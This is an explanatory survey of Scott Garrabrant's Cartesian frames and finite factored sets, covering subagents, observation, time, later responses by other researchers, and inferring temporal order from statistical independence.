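Moving one of a person's choices into the environment also gives a multiplicative subagent of that person. Garrabrant calls this externalizing. Shah's example is somebody deciding whether to cook or eat out, and then which recipe to follow or which restaurant to visit.

Suppose she knows two recipes and three restaurants, so she has five options. If she commits to cooking, she has two left. Externalizing the choice between cooking and eating out gives that choice to the environment, so she needs a plan for either case. Each plan is one recipe and one restaurant, which gives her 2 × 3 = 6 options. That is one more than she started with, but she has less control because she can no longer decide whether to eat at home. The new frame describes the part of her mind that carries out a decision after another part has made it.

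The reverse operation, internalizing, moves a choice from the environment to the agent. Internalizing the choice between cooking and eating out restores her original frame. But the two operations do not always cancel. Externalizing the weather changes nothing, because the environment already decides it, but then internalizing the weather lets the agent choose whether it rains.

### Time in a game of chess

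Externalizing also lets frames represent the passage of time. In Shah's example, Alice plays chess with the white pieces against Bob. Her options are complete policies for the game, and each possible world is a complete game. She sees Bob's first move before she makes her second, but she cannot observe it in this frame. Observation requires that all her choices can depend on his move, and her first move cannot.

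Externalizing Alice's first move leaves an agent that is Alice from her second move onwards. Everything this agent chooses can depend on Bob's first move, so that move becomes observable. Externalizing her second move as well leaves Alice from her third move onwards, who can observe Bob's first two moves and no longer controls her own first two. Repeating the step gives a sequence of frames, each a multiplicative subagent of the one before.

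Chess is too large to write out, but Garrabrant works through a smaller game in which Yosef picks the first digit of a three-digit binary number, Zoe picks the second, and Yosef picks the third. Zoe has four policies: always pick 0, always pick 1, copy Yosef's first digit, or pick its opposite. Yosef has eight, because he can combine either first digit with any of four rules for responding to Zoe.

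Yosef cannot observe Zoe's digit in this frame. If he could, he would have an option that starts with 0 whenever Zoe's digit is 0 and with 1 whenever it is 1. Suppose Zoe always picks the opposite of his digit. If he starts with 0, she picks 1, so the option requires him to start with 1, but then she picks 0. The option is impossible for the same reason as option c in the earlier proof.

Externalizing the first digit gives the environment four options, one for each possible pair of first and second digits. Yosef now only picks a third digit for each pair, which he can do in 2⁴ = 16 ways. Because every combination is available, he can now observe Zoe's digit.

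Garrabrant proved that, in general, externalizing more of an agent's choices in this way never gives the agent a new controllable property and never takes away an observable one. He describes time as a process in which an agent gives up control of the world in exchange for the ability to base its choices on it.

Garrabrant preferred externalizing, which keeps the games that can no longer happen. After Yosef picks his first digit, he still has a plan for the case in which he had picked the other one. One could instead treat each move as a commitment and delete those games.

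To get the sequence of frames, one has to supply a list of stages, such as "the first digit" and "the first two digits". The theorem then describes what happens to control and observation from one stage to the next, but it does not yet explain where time comes from. Garrabrant wrote at the end of the series that most of what he wanted from frames concerned time, and that he had only begun to explore it.

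### Chu spaces, and what Garrabrant added

Cartesian frames are exactly Chu spaces, as Garrabrant acknowledged in his first post. Mathematicians have studied these structures, named after Po-Hsiang Chu, since the late 1970s. The existing theory already included morphisms, the rule for composing them and the operation that swaps rows with columns. It also included several ways of combining two Chu spaces, which correspond to the connectives of linear logic, a logic that treats premises as resources to be used up.

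Garrabrant's contribution was to interpret the rows as an agent's choices and the columns as its environment's, and to ask questions that follow from this reading. He defined controllable and observable properties, proved that they never overlap, and gave accounts of subagents and time. He said he used a new name because the interpretation "also highlights different mathematical questions".

The product of two frames has all the columns of both, and each of its rows combines a row from one frame with a row from the other. For example, in one frame it is raining and the agent chooses whether to carry an umbrella, and in another it is sunny and the agent makes the same choice. Their product has two columns and 2 × 2 = 4 rows, and it is the table for the agent that can see the weather.

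Another way to test whether an agent can observe a property is to split its frame into one that assumes the property holds and one that assumes it does not, then take the product of the two. If the product is equivalent to the original frame, the agent can observe the property. For the agent that cannot see the weather, splitting the frame by rain and sun and taking the product gives four rows instead of the original two, so the agent fails the test.

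Such results do not depend on how likely any column is or how much the agent values any outcome. The theory describes what an agent could do and leaves out what it will or should do, so it has no counterpart to expected utility. Garrabrant and colleagues suggested adding probabilities and utilities later.

Frames also don't represent logical uncertainty. A frame specifies the possible worlds and the world that each pair of choices produces, even if working them out would take a long calculation. Garrabrant called connecting frames with logical uncertainty a major open problem. He soon became dissatisfied with a more basic assumption, that the agent and the environment can choose independently of each other, and his attempt to derive that independence led to finite factored sets.

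## After 2020: who took up Cartesian frames

In *Introduction to Cartesian Frames*, Garrabrant asked for collaborators and wrote that he would be happy if a decent-sized group of forum members came to find frames as natural to use as the agent-environment model. He scheduled two online talks and office hours on four Sundays. Early readers were enthusiastic, but few went on to use the mathematics, and most of those who did took only the table of choices, not the theorems about it.

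### What early readers valued

Shah devoted an issue of the Alignment Newsletter to the series. He wrote that people in AI safety had argued for years about where to draw the line around an agent, and that frames were the first good way to compare different lines. He thought the account of observation was the most interesting part. He already liked the idea that to observe something is to be able to base one's decisions on it, but he had not realised that the environment alone must then determine the observed fact.

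He also warned readers not to expect a method for finding agents in a neural network, since a frame assumes that something makes choices. For the same reason, frames do not apply directly to deterministic physical laws.

Shah judges a theory partly by whether he can explain its main results without difficult notation. He had not read most of the proofs, but he could reconstruct convincing informal arguments for many of the theorems. The general definition of a subagent did not meet his standard, so he left it out, along with the category theory (the mathematics of structures and the mappings between them) that Garrabrant used in much of the series. Garrabrant and his co-authors later called subagents the theory's most intriguing feature.

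Ben Pace, one of LessWrong's administrators, reviewed the first post in December 2021. He valued its idea of control. On his reading, people have more agency the more facts about the world they can force to be true, and they give some of it up whenever they treat a constraint as fixed. The mathematics meant nothing to him on his first few readings, until he had seen some examples. He endorsed the post mainly because he thought it captured something philosophically important.

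### Two objections to the definition of observation

Shah compared an agent to a neural network that "chooses" its own parameters. The network observes its inputs if it can implement every function from inputs to outputs. But he noted that this definition of observation is all-or-nothing, since an agent that lacks even one of the required policies does not observe the property.

Even a single artificial neuron can fail this test. One such neuron has two inputs, each 0 or 1, and outputs 1 if a weighted sum of the inputs exceeds a threshold. The neuron's options are its possible weights and thresholds, the environment picks the inputs, and each world records the inputs and the output. One option copies the second input and another reverses it. To observe the first input, the neuron would need an option that copies the second input when the first is 1 and reverses it when the first is 0. That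 option would output 1 exactly when the two inputs are equal, which no choice of weights and threshold can do. So by the definition, the neuron cannot observe its first input, although its output can depend on it. Garrabrant had hoped that deriving observation from the table would make observation easier to approximate, but the series does not define partial observation.

A commenter on the first post raised a problem about physics. Frames are interesting only if different pairs of choices can lead to the same world. Otherwise an agent with several options can't observe anything of interest, as with the prime-testing system when the worlds include its temperature.

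The commenter pointed out that the laws of physics at the smallest scale do not merge different states, so the worlds in a useful frame must be simplified descriptions. But it is unclear why other agents should share worlds that were simplified to suit one agent. The theory has a way to translate between coarse and fine descriptions, but no rule for choosing one.

### A version for philosophers

Garrabrant and colleagues said their 2021 paper for philosophers covered a fragment of the framework. They kept frames, morphisms, levels of description and subagents, and moved most of the category theory to an appendix. They left out controllable and observable properties, which Pace and Shah had liked best.

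They argued to philosophers that frames describe sets of acts themselves, whereas decision theorists usually take a set of acts as given and ask which is best. One application they proposed was to the independence thesis, the claim that rational individuals can form an irrational group, and irrational individuals a rational one. Earlier researchers tested this by modelling whether ways of learning that succeed for one person also succeed in a group. In those models, a group counts as rational if all its members succeed, and it has no options of its own.

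A frame can give a group its own options. Two people who must both sign a deal have two options each, but as a pair they have four, and only the pair can guarantee that the deal goes through. One could then ask whether the pair maximises expected utility, just as one could for each person. In Kenneth Arrow's theorem on voting, by contrast, the members and the group all rank the same alternatives. Garrabrant and colleagues also suggested asking how badly a group fails when some of its members want different things, and which members are most important to keep aligned with the group.

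The paper does not carry out any of these applications, and the one on groups would first need the probabilities that the theory lacks.

### Checking the proofs by computer

One reader set out to translate Garrabrant's results into higher-order logic, a formal language in which a computer can check proofs, and asked whether covering only finite frames would matter.

Infinite frames cause trouble because one of Garrabrant's operations takes two frames and produces a third whose agent's options are the morphisms between them. If the first two are finite, so is the third. For example, there are at most 4 × 4 = 16 morphisms from one frame with two rows and two columns to another. Whole numbers are therefore enough to label the options of every finite agent. But an agent with infinitely many options can have more functions from its options to themselves than it has options. The new frame then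 needs a larger supply of labels, and repeating the operation can require a larger one still.

The reader wanted a single set containing all the frames over some given worlds, but argued that no such set exists if infinite frames are allowed. If it did, any collection of its members could serve as the options of some agent, and so would give a frame. Different collections would give different frames, so the set would have at least as many members as subsets. But Georg Cantor proved that every set has more subsets than members. This limit is a fact about sets, not a defect of higher-order logic, but the reader saw no neat way to avoid it in that language.

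Garrabrant replied that little would be lost, because he had mostly imagined finite frames. He thought infinite ones might be needed if somebody extended the theory to players who randomise, since a player can choose among infinitely many probabilities.

The reader was probably Ramana Kumar. CakeML's *The Candle Interactive Theorem Prover* lists Kumar's papers on the foundations of higher-order logic, and Garrabrant and colleagues thank Kumar in their 2021 paper. Another reader encoded one of Garrabrant's examples in Avalog, an experimental theorem prover, but described the result as very basic.

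### Adding probabilities

In February 2021 Stuart Armstrong, a researcher at Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute, related frames to his own "generalised models", each of which consists of a list of features, a set of combinations of their values, and a probability for each combination.

Armstrong had designed these models to study what happens to a concept when the picture of the world behind it breaks down. In *“Generalised” models*, he mentions the move from Newton's physics to relativity. Another of his examples is a Croatian communist and Yugoslav nationalist in the 1980s, whose strong preferences left a great deal undefined.

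To turn a frame into a generalised model, Armstrong lists every combination of an agent option, an environment option and a world. He gives a combination a positive probability exactly when the two options produce that world. For the agent that cannot see the weather, there are 2 × 2 × 4 = 16 combinations, and four get a positive probability. If the chance of rain is 30% and the agent is equally likely to carry the umbrella or leave it, the two with rain get 0.15 each and the two with sun get 0.35 each.

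He proved that every frame and every morphism comes from generalised models in this way. Many models give the same frame, because the frame does not record the probabilities. The translation also works for coarser worlds, each formed by merging worlds and adding up their probabilities.

This shows that frames are compatible with probabilities, which Garrabrant and colleagues listed as missing later that year. But Armstrong's probabilities also cover the agent's own choices, which Garrabrant had deliberately left open. Armstrong did not go on to work out what control, observation or subagents look like in a generalised model.

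### Boundaries of living things

Andrew Critch, a co-author of "Logical Induction", began a series of forum posts in July 2022 on boundaries, such as cell membranes, garden fences and national borders. In *«Boundaries» Sequence* he set out to connect an idea missing from the foundations of game theory to problems in AI alignment and existential risk. In *«Boundaries», Part 3a*, published that October, he compared his definition to a Cartesian frame extended over time.

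Critch divides the state of the world at each moment into four parts: the interior of a living system, an active boundary through which it acts, a passive boundary through which it perceives, and the environment. In a perfect boundary, the environment affects the interior only through the passive part, and the interior affects the environment only through the active part.

Critch measures how much real boundaries leak. Infiltration is the information that the environment's present state gives about the system's next state, beyond what the system's own present state gives. If a virus of one of two equally likely strains enters a cell without affecting the membrane, and the cell's next state shows which strain it was, the infiltration at that step is one bit. Exfiltration measures leaks in the other direction.

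A frame has no such measure because it assumes that the agent and the environment choose independently. Critch works with probabilities that change from one moment to the next, and he doesn't use morphisms, subagents or the theorem about control and observation. He does share with Garrabrant the idea of writing the state of the world as a combination of an inside and an outside.

Garrabrant called Critch's post his favourite thing on LessWrong in the past year. He thought Critch was right to separate influence going in from influence going out, which he himself had been treating as symmetric. He disagreed mainly with Critch taking time and the division of the world into parts as given.

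He explained the second point by distinguishing boundaries from frames. A boundary sorts objects into inside and outside, while a frame describes each possible state by the answers to two independent questions. Suppose a world has two lamps, each on or off. A boundary can put one lamp inside and the other outside. The two questions in a frame can also be whether the lamps match and whether the first one is on. The answers can vary independently and together determine the state of both lamps, but whether the lamps match has no location. Garrabrant wanted this freedom so that he could describe things like genes, memes and algorithms, which, unlike animals, are not located in one place.

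Critch replied that he wanted his definition to cover social boundaries as well as physical ones. This narrows the disagreement, since his formulas require only that the state divide into four parts, which need not be regions of space.

### Characters inside a language model

*Informal Safety Guarantees for Simulated Optimizers Through Extrapolation from Partial Simulations* (Marks, 2024) applies Cartesian frames to language models. Marks follows the view that a model trained to predict text is a simulator, which can produce many different characters without being any one of them. A theory of simulators therefore has to describe worlds with many agents.

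A frame has two dimensions, and Marks adds another for each additional agent. If three people can each press a button or not, the result is a 2 × 2 × 2 block. Garrabrant already had operations for combining several agents' frames, and Marks offers the block as simpler notation.

Marks defines control and observation for each agent in the block and adds weaker, probabilistic versions. A property is "manageable" if an agent can make it hold with at least a required probability, given how the others are likely to behave. Suppose Alice wants nobody to press the button, and each of the other two agents has a 95% chance of leaving it alone, independently of the other. If she doesn't press it, it has a 90.25% chance of staying unpressed. She cannot prevent a press in Garrabrant's sense, but keeping the button unpressed is manageable for her if the required probability is 90%.

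This addresses a weakness in Garrabrant's definition, under which an agent has no control if a meteor is even possible. However, Marks does not specify where the probabilities come from. Marks also misstates Garrabrant's definition of prevention in one formula, though the version for many agents is correct.

In the model of the simulator itself, Marks drops the division between agent and environment as an unnecessary complication and keeps only the characters. The safety argument relies on the Löbian obstacle, a result in logic that predates Cartesian frames. A reasoner cannot in general prove that everything it can prove is true, so it cannot fully trust another reasoner that uses the same rules of proof. Marks uses this to argue that one character cannot prove another safe by inspecting its design. In the abstract, Marks calls such a proof impossible, but in the body of the paper, Marks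 says only that it might be. Marks proposes evaluating simple simulations instead and extrapolating to more complex ones.

### Since 2024

Marks's paper appeared in January 2024 and seems to be the only later research paper that builds on frames. The forum page for Garrabrant's introduction lists more than fifty posts and comments that link to it, including the eleven later posts in his own series. Only five date from 2024 or later, the last from November 2025. Three of these are comments, and two of the five concern boundaries. The list leaves out anyone who used frames without linking to the first post, but it suggests little recent activity.

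Garrabrant had also moved on from Cartesian frames. When Critch suggested in their exchange about boundaries that "Cartesian factorizations" would be a clearer name for frames, Garrabrant replied that renaming them seemed to have little benefit and that he cared more about developing finite factored sets.

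## 2021: finite factored sets, a theory of time without causal graphs

Garrabrant told Filan that after he finished the series on Cartesian frames, it bothered him that the frames assume the agent and environment are independent. He wanted to start with a plain set of possibilities and state when that set is a product of independent choices.

His answer was the finite factored set, which he presented in a talk transcribed as MIRI's *Finite Factored Sets* (2021). *Temporal Inference with Finite Factored Sets* (Garrabrant, 2021) followed in September with the full theory and proofs.

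### What carried over from Cartesian frames

The new theory represents everything as a partition of one set, whether it is an agent's choice, a fact about its surroundings or a description of the whole world. A partition divides a set into non-overlapping parts, and it works as a question with one answer per part. "Does the agent carry an umbrella?" divides the four umbrella worlds into two parts, and "Is it raining?" divides them differently.

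Cartesian frames are a special case of finite factored sets. A set that is the product of two independent questions, together with a function from its elements to possible worlds, is a Cartesian frame, except that nothing marks which question is the agent's choice and which is the environment's.

Garrabrant also translated the idea of a subagent into the new theory, where C is a subagent of D if D screens C off from the world. One partition screens off a second from a third if, once somebody knows the answer to the first, the answer to the second gives no further information about the third. Suppose Alice sits on a company's board, and a factory opens only if the board approves it and the builder finishes on time. Alice's vote affects the factory only through the board's decision, so once somebody knows that decision, her vote gives no further information about whether the factory will open.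 She therefore counts as a subagent of the board.

The translation loses the direction of the relation. If the decision screens Alice's vote off from the factory, it also screens the factory off from Alice's vote. By the same definition, the factory is a subagent of the board in a "world" that consists of Alice's vote. The original definition for frames did not allow this swap. Filan asked whether restricting which partitions count as agents could restore the direction. Garrabrant saw no good reason to restrict them, because he wanted definitions that do not depend on first deciding what an agent is. He admitted that he was now a little more confused about how to define an agent.

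### Pearl's causal graphs

Garrabrant modelled the theory on Pearl's work, which derives causal graphs from statistics. His slides for *Finite Factored Sets* use a standard example of such a graph, in which the season affects whether a sprinkler runs and whether it rains. The sprinkler and the rain can each wet the pavement, and wet pavement is slippery. The graph has five variables and five arrows. One variable comes before another if a path of arrows leads from the first to the second.

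A rule called d-separation identifies which variables are independent of each other given observations of certain others. Every path in the graph can carry a dependence unless something blocks it. Observing the season blocks the path through the season between the sprinkler and the rain, and observing whether the pavement is wet blocks the path from rain to slipperiness. Observing a variable where two arrows meet unblocks the path instead. For example, the path through the pavement between the sprinkler and the rain is blocked until somebody looks at the pavement. If the pavement is wet and the sprinkler was off, it must have rained. Two variables are d-separated if every path between them is blocked, and they are then independent in every probability distribution that fits the graph.

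Pearl's methods use this rule in reverse. Suppose that A and B are independent in the data but each is correlated with C. Then C does not cause A or B, because if it did, A and B would normally be correlated. Two variables are not enough for such an inference. If A and B are correlated, A may cause B, B may cause A, or something else may cause both.

Garrabrant admires this work, but he thinks it relies on more than statistics, because somebody has already chosen the variables. For example, a doctor who has misidentified a symptom may reason correctly from the wrong list of variables. One could try to avoid the choice by including every definable variable, which means every partition of the set of outcomes. Two yes-or-no variables have four outcomes, which can be partitioned in 15 ways. But many of the resulting variables are functions of others, as when the answers to two questions determine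 whether the answers match. Garrabrant objects that the methods he most admires, from the early chapters of Pearl's book *Causality*, cannot infer causes among variables linked in this way.

Garrabrant told Filan that his deeper disagreement with Pearl is about what a variable is. In a causal graph, one can ask whether Y depends on X or on a perfect copy of X. Garrabrant thinks a variable is nothing more than the information it carries, so he considers the question meaningless.

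### Factorizations

A factorization of a set is a set of partitions, called factors, such that if you pick one part from every factor, the chosen parts always have exactly one element in common. Each factor must have at least two parts. A finite factored set is a finite set together with one of its factorizations.

The four strings of two bits show the definition at work.

| | Second bit is 0 | Second bit is 1 |
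|---|---|---|
| First bit is 0 | 00 | 01 |
| First bit is 1 | 10 | 11 |

"What is the first bit?" and "What is the second bit?" form a factorization, because each pair of answers picks out one string. So do "What is the first bit?" and "Do the bits differ?", since if the first bit is 1 and the bits differ, for example, the string is 10. "What is the second bit?" and "Do the bits differ?" form a third. The fourth has one factor, the question "Which string is it?", with four answers. There are no others, because the factors' numbers of parts must multiply to four and only three partitions divide the set into two equal halves.

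Shah gives an example with six items: chai, caesar salad, lasagna, lava cake, sprite and strawberry sorbet. The type of food (drink, dessert or savoury) and the temperature (hot or cold) form a factorization of this set. The starting letter and the temperature do not, even though they also have three and two possible answers, because lasagna and lava cake are both hot and start with L, while no item is cold and starts with L.

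A set with a prime number of elements has only one factorization, which has a single factor. For composite sizes, the number of factorizations grows quickly, from 61 for six elements to 1,681 for eight and more than 4 × 10²¹ for 24. Garrabrant was surprised that the On-Line Encyclopedia of Integer Sequences did not list these numbers, and he added them in April 2021. He took their absence as a sign that nobody had studied factorizations before.

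### History and time

The history of a question is the smallest set of factors whose answers settle it. If the factors are the first and second bits, the history of "What is the first bit?" contains only the first bit, and the history of "Do the bits differ?" contains both.

Every question has a single smallest set of factors that settles it. Suppose that two sets of factors, C and D, each settle a question, and take two elements s and t that agree on all the factors C and D share. Every combination of answers to the factors exists, so some element r agrees with s on C and with t on all the other factors. It gives the same answer to the question as s, because they agree on C, and the same answer as t, because they agree on D. Therefore s and t give the same answer, so the shared factors are enough to settle the question.

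Garrabrant calls two partitions orthogonal if their histories share no factor. One partition is before another if its history is contained in the other's, and strictly before it if the other's history also contains at least one more factor. He compares this with physics, where if one event can affect another, anything that could have influenced the first could also have influenced the second.

His main illustration is the Game of Life, in which each cell of a grid is alive or dead, and its next state depends on its own state and those of its eight neighbours. The factors are the states of the cells on the starting board. The history of a cell's state contains nine starting cells after one step and 25 after two. A cell's state after one step is therefore before its own state and its neighbours' states after two steps. The states of two cells after one step are orthogonal if the cells are at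 least three rows or columns apart, because their histories do not overlap. Garrabrant built small patterns to check that every cell in a history can affect the later state.

Factors usually differ from the variables in a causal graph, because factors must be independent of each other. In a graph, an arrow might go from "it rains" to "the sidewalk is wet". Shah translates this into three factors: whether it rains, whether the sidewalk gets wet if it rains, and whether the sidewalk gets wet if it doesn't rain. The history of "it rains" contains only the first factor, while the history of "the sidewalk is wet" contains all three, so the rain comes first. In the comments on the forum copy of the talk, *Finite Factored Sets*, Paul Christiano gave a similar translation for any causal graph. Each variable in a graph is a function of its parents and some independent noise. In a factored set, only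 the independent sources of noise are factors, and everything else can be any function of them.

These definitions make time depend on the factorization. If the factors are the first and second bits, neither bit is before the other, and both are strictly before whether they differ. If the factors are the first bit and whether the bits differ, the second bit depends on both factors, so the first bit is strictly before the second.

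A less detailed description of something never comes after a more detailed one, because whatever determines the details also determines the less detailed description. Garrabrant hoped this would help with the causal loops that had troubled him for years. An agent predicts the effects of an action, chooses because of the prediction, and then brings about the effects, so the effects seem to come both before and after the choice. He suggests treating the prediction as a less detailed version of the effects. Then the prediction can come before the choice and the choice before the full effects, with no loop. He presents this only as a sketch of a solution.

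### Conditional orthogonality

Learning a fact can connect questions that were separate. Suppose the two factors are whether the sprinkler runs and whether it rains, and the pavement is wet if either happens. The factors are orthogonal, but learning that the pavement is wet connects them, as in Pearl's graph.

To capture this, Garrabrant defines the history of a question given an event E, where E is the set of elements that remain possible. The history is the smallest set H of factors that meets two conditions. First, within E, the answers to the factors in H determine the answer to the question. Second, for any two elements of E, the element that matches the first on H and the second on all other factors is also in E. The second condition ensures that E creates no dependence between the factors in H and those outside H.

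Given wet pavement, three combinations remain: sprinkler only, rain only, and both. "Does it rain?" alone determines whether it rains, so it meets the first condition but fails the second. Combining "no rain" from the sprinkler-only case with "no sprinkler" from the rain-only case gives a dry pavement, which is outside E. Given wet pavement, the history of the rain therefore includes the sprinkler and the history of the sprinkler includes the rain, so the two histories overlap.

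Two partitions are orthogonal given E if their histories given E share no factor. They are orthogonal given a third partition if this holds for each of its parts. Conditional orthogonality replaces d-separation, and it is the precise meaning of "screens off" in the new definition of a subagent. Partitions that are not orthogonal can become orthogonal given an observation. In the Game of Life, if the histories of two later cells share only two starting cells, fixing the states of those starting cells makes the later cells orthogonal.

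Garrabrant uses the same relation to redefine observation. An agent making a choice observes an event if the choice is orthogonal to whether the event happens and, when the event does not happen, to everything the agent cares about. The agent can then safely act as if the event has happened. The agent that looks out of the window before deciding about its umbrella has two independent plans, one for rain and one for sun. The plan for rain does not affect the weather and makes no difference if the sun shines, so the agent observes rain when choosing that plan. The perfect predictor's note about the umbrella fails the first condition because its contents depend on the choice.

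Counterfactual mugging, a puzzle from decision theory, fails the second condition. In the puzzle, a being tosses a coin. If it lands tails, the being asks the agent for money. If it lands heads, the being pays the agent a large sum, but only if it predicts that the agent would have handed over the money after tails. An agent who sees tails cannot treat heads as irrelevant, because its choice affects whether it would have been paid after heads, so by Garrabrant's definition it does not observe the tails.

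### The fundamental theorem

To connect these definitions with data, Garrabrant considers only probability distributions that respect the factorization. In such a distribution the factors are independent, so the probability of an element is the product of the probabilities of its answers to all the factors. His fundamental theorem is that X and Y are orthogonal given Z if and only if, in every such distribution and for all answers x, y and z,

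P(x and z) × P(y and z) = P(x and y and z) × P(z).

This equation is the usual definition of X and Y being independent given Z. The theorem matches Pearl's result about d-separation, but it applies to every partition of the set rather than a chosen list of variables.

The word "every" matters because a particular distribution can make two entangled questions independent by accident. Suppose the factors are two bits. If the second bit is 1 with probability 30%, the bits differ 30% of the time when the first bit is 0 and 70% of the time when it is 1, so whether they differ depends on the first bit. If the second bit is a fair coin, both figures are 50%, and whether the bits differ is independent of the first bit. The 30% distribution is enough to show that the two questions are not orthogonal.

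The proof turns events into polynomials. Let p₀ and p₁ be the chances of no sprinkler and sprinkler, and q₀ and q₁ the chances of no rain and rain. The polynomial for "it rains" is p₀q₁ + p₁q₁, which splits into (p₀ + p₁) × q₁, with one piece for the sprinkler and one for the rain. The polynomial for "the pavement is wet" is p₀q₁ + p₁q₀ + p₁q₁, which does not split, reflecting the entanglement of sprinkler and rain. If an independence holds for all probabilities, the two sides of its equation must be the same polynomial. Polynomials break into irreducible pieces in only one way, as whole numbers break into primes, and Garrabrant uses this to show that the histories cannot overlap.

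### Which bit came first

In practice, we observe outcomes and their frequencies, not a factorization. Suppose a device produces two bits, and after a very large number of trials the frequencies are as follows.

| Outcome | Probability | First bit | Second bit | Do the bits differ? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 00 | 1% | 0 | 0 | no |
| 01 | 9% | 0 | 1 | yes |
| 10 | 81% | 1 | 0 | yes |
| 11 | 9% | 1 | 1 | no |

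The two bits are dependent. The first is 0 in 10% of trials and the second is 0 in 82%, so if they were independent, 00 would have a probability of 8.2%, but it has 1%. With only these two variables, Pearl's methods can't show the direction of influence.

But the first bit is independent of whether the bits differ. They differ in 90% of trials, and the first bit is 0 in 10%. Both happen in 9%, which is 90% × 10%. The same holds for the other three combinations.

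Garrabrant allows any model consisting of a finite factored set, possibly much larger than the set of four outcomes, and a function that assigns an outcome to each of its elements. The model must make questions orthogonal where the data show independence and entangled where they show dependence. One may conclude that X is before Y only if that is true in every such model. There are infinitely many such models, so the conclusion needs a proof.

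Here the proof is short. Call the histories of the first bit, the second bit and the difference H₁, H₂ and H_D.

The second bit and the difference together determine the first bit, so every factor in H₁ is in H₂ or H_D. The first bit is independent of the difference, so H₁ and H_D share no factor. Every factor in H₁ is therefore in H₂, which means the first bit is before the second.

The same argument with the first bit and the difference swapped shows that everything in H_D is also in H₂. H_D contains at least one factor, because the bits sometimes differ and sometimes don't. That factor is in H₂ but not in H₁, so the first bit is strictly before the second in every model that fits the data.

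One process with these frequencies is a noisy telephone line. The sender transmits a 1 in 90% of cases, and the line flips the bit in 90% of cases, whichever bit the sender transmits. The first bit is the one sent, the second is the one received, and the difference shows whether the line flipped the bit.

A second example in Garrabrant's paper adds a third bit. A relay receives the second bit and either passes it on, sends a 0 regardless or sends a 1 regardless. Given the second bit, the third is then independent of the first bit and of whether the first two differ. Garrabrant proves that independences of this kind, together with a few dependences, imply an order in time for the three bits. The model has 2 × 2 × 3 = 12 elements but only eight possible outcomes, because an observer who sees the relay receive a 0 and send a 0 cannot tell whether it copied the bit or ignored it. Garrabrant therefore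 lets the factored set be larger than the set of outcomes.

### What the inference assumes

The argument about the two bits treats an independence in the data as a sign of orthogonality, but a coincidence could produce the same data even if the second bit came first. Suppose a program picks the second bit first, making it 1 with probability 18%. If it is 1, the program picks the first bit with a fair coin. If it is 0, the program makes the first bit 1 with probability 81/82. This gives exactly the frequencies in the table.

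In this program, the first bit is independent of whether the bits differ only because the probabilities have particular values. If 81/82 became 9/10, the first bit would be 0 in 17.2% of trials and the bits would differ in 82.8%. If these events were independent, 01 would occur in about 14% of trials, but it would actually occur in 9%. With the telephone line, the first bit and the difference stay independent whatever the sending and flipping rates are. Garrabrant assumes, as Pearl does, that probabilities are in "general position", meaning that independences arise from the structure and not from special values.

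Probabilities of exactly one half break this assumption. In the comments on *Finite Factored Sets*, a reader gave the example of whether a person is above the median height and whether they are above the median age. Suppose 40% of people are above both medians, 40% are below both, and 10% fall into each of the mixed groups. Height is then independent of whether the two answers differ, and so is age. The argument would put height strictly before age and age strictly before height, which is impossible, so no factored set fits the data. Garrabrant replied that one should avoid probabilities of one half in this framework without a specific reason to use them.

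That restriction matters most when a reasoner assigns equal probabilities out of ignorance. After discovering logical induction, Garrabrant had hoped to use its probabilities to work out which mathematical facts come before others. He now thought that Pearl's methods could never have done this, because so many logical sentences are functions of others, and that factored sets came closer. But he expected logical inductors to often give four possibilities about 25% each. If two bits encode those possibilities, then the first bit, the second bit and whether they differ are pairwise independent, although any two of them determine the third.

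The inference also needs a lot of data. Observed frequencies never satisfy an independence exactly, and Garrabrant told Filan that the method makes most sense for trials one can repeat an enormous number of times.

It can also miss an order that exists. The same reader suggested comparing whether a person has a car on Monday with whether they have one on Tuesday. If people without a car are more likely to get one than owners are to lose theirs, Monday's answer is not independent of whether the answer changes, so the argument does not apply. The argument works for the telephone line because the line flips a 0 as often as a 1.

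Even where the argument succeeds, "before" may not have its ordinary meaning. In another of the reader's examples, Bob looks inside ten envelopes and tells Alice what is in three of them. The contents of the envelopes are the factors, so the history of Alice's knowledge has three factors and the history of Bob's has ten. This puts Alice's knowledge strictly before Bob's, although she got it from him. The reader thought the relation was closer to "depends on fewer basic facts" than to causation. Garrabrant partly agreed, and said this was one reason he spoke of time instead of causes. In his view, what Alice knows is just the information about three envelopes, which is before the information about all ten, however she got it.

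Garrabrant had another reason for calling the relation time. X is before Y exactly when every question orthogonal to Y is also orthogonal to X, so the relation can be defined without histories. Anything useless for learning about Y is therefore useless for learning about X too. A scientist who wants to know what would happen if she changed X would need more than this property.

### Blue and grue

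Garrabrant also uses the telephone line to compare concepts, adapting a puzzle that the philosopher Nelson Goodman published in 1955. Suppose a symbol is either 0 or 1 and either blue or green. Call it grue if it is a green 0 or a blue 1, and bleen if it is a blue 0 or a green 1. Somebody who grew up with these words could describe every symbol by its number and whether it is grue. To that person, "blue" would be the odd word, meaning "grue and 1, or bleen and 0", so the definitions alone don't make either vocabulary simpler.

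The statistics can favour one of them. Suppose that 90% of the symbols are 1s and, independently, 90% are blue. Then 81% are blue 1s and 1% are green 0s, so 82% are grue. Grueness depends on number, since 90% of the 1s are grue but only 10% of the 0s are. This is the table of the two bits, with number as the first bit, colour as the difference and grueness as the second bit. By the same proof, number and colour are both strictly before grueness. Garrabrant concludes that they are the more basic concepts and that grueness is derived from them. If the symbols had instead come from a process that chose number and grueness independently, the same reasoning would imply that grueness is basic and colour is derived.

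This does not answer Goodman's original puzzle. He called a thing grue if somebody examines it before a certain date and it is green, or if nobody does and it is blue. Every emerald examined so far is both green and grue, so both words fit all the data and frequencies cannot distinguish them. Garrabrant's version works because his symbols vary in number and colour.

He mentioned a possible use for this to Filan when they discussed neural networks. Researchers often look for concepts in a trained network one neuron at a time, as if each neuron were a separate quantity. Garrabrant suggested that neurons might be more like grueness, mixtures of something simpler that the right factorization would reveal. He did not expect anyone to apply his mathematics to networks directly.

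## 2021 to 2026: extensions and criticisms of finite factored sets

MIRI's transcript of the 2021 talk ends with a list of nineteen projects for developing factored sets. Seven concern inferring an order in time from data, four concern infinite sets, and eight concern embedded agents, the group that excited Garrabrant most. Most of the progress since then has been on infinite sets, mostly by Matthias Mayer, who later became Garrabrant's co-author. There is little sign of progress on the inference projects, which could have given the theory a practical use.

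### Infinite sets

The 2021 theory covers only finite sets, so it excludes quantities such as temperature that can take any value in a range. Under Garrabrant's fundamental theorem, orthogonality is equivalent to independence in every distribution that respects the factorization. He suspected that the theorem would still hold if a factor could have infinitely many answers, as long as there were only finitely many factors, but he expected it to fail in general with infinitely many factors. A forum contributor called Diffractor took up the case of countably many factors in September 2021.

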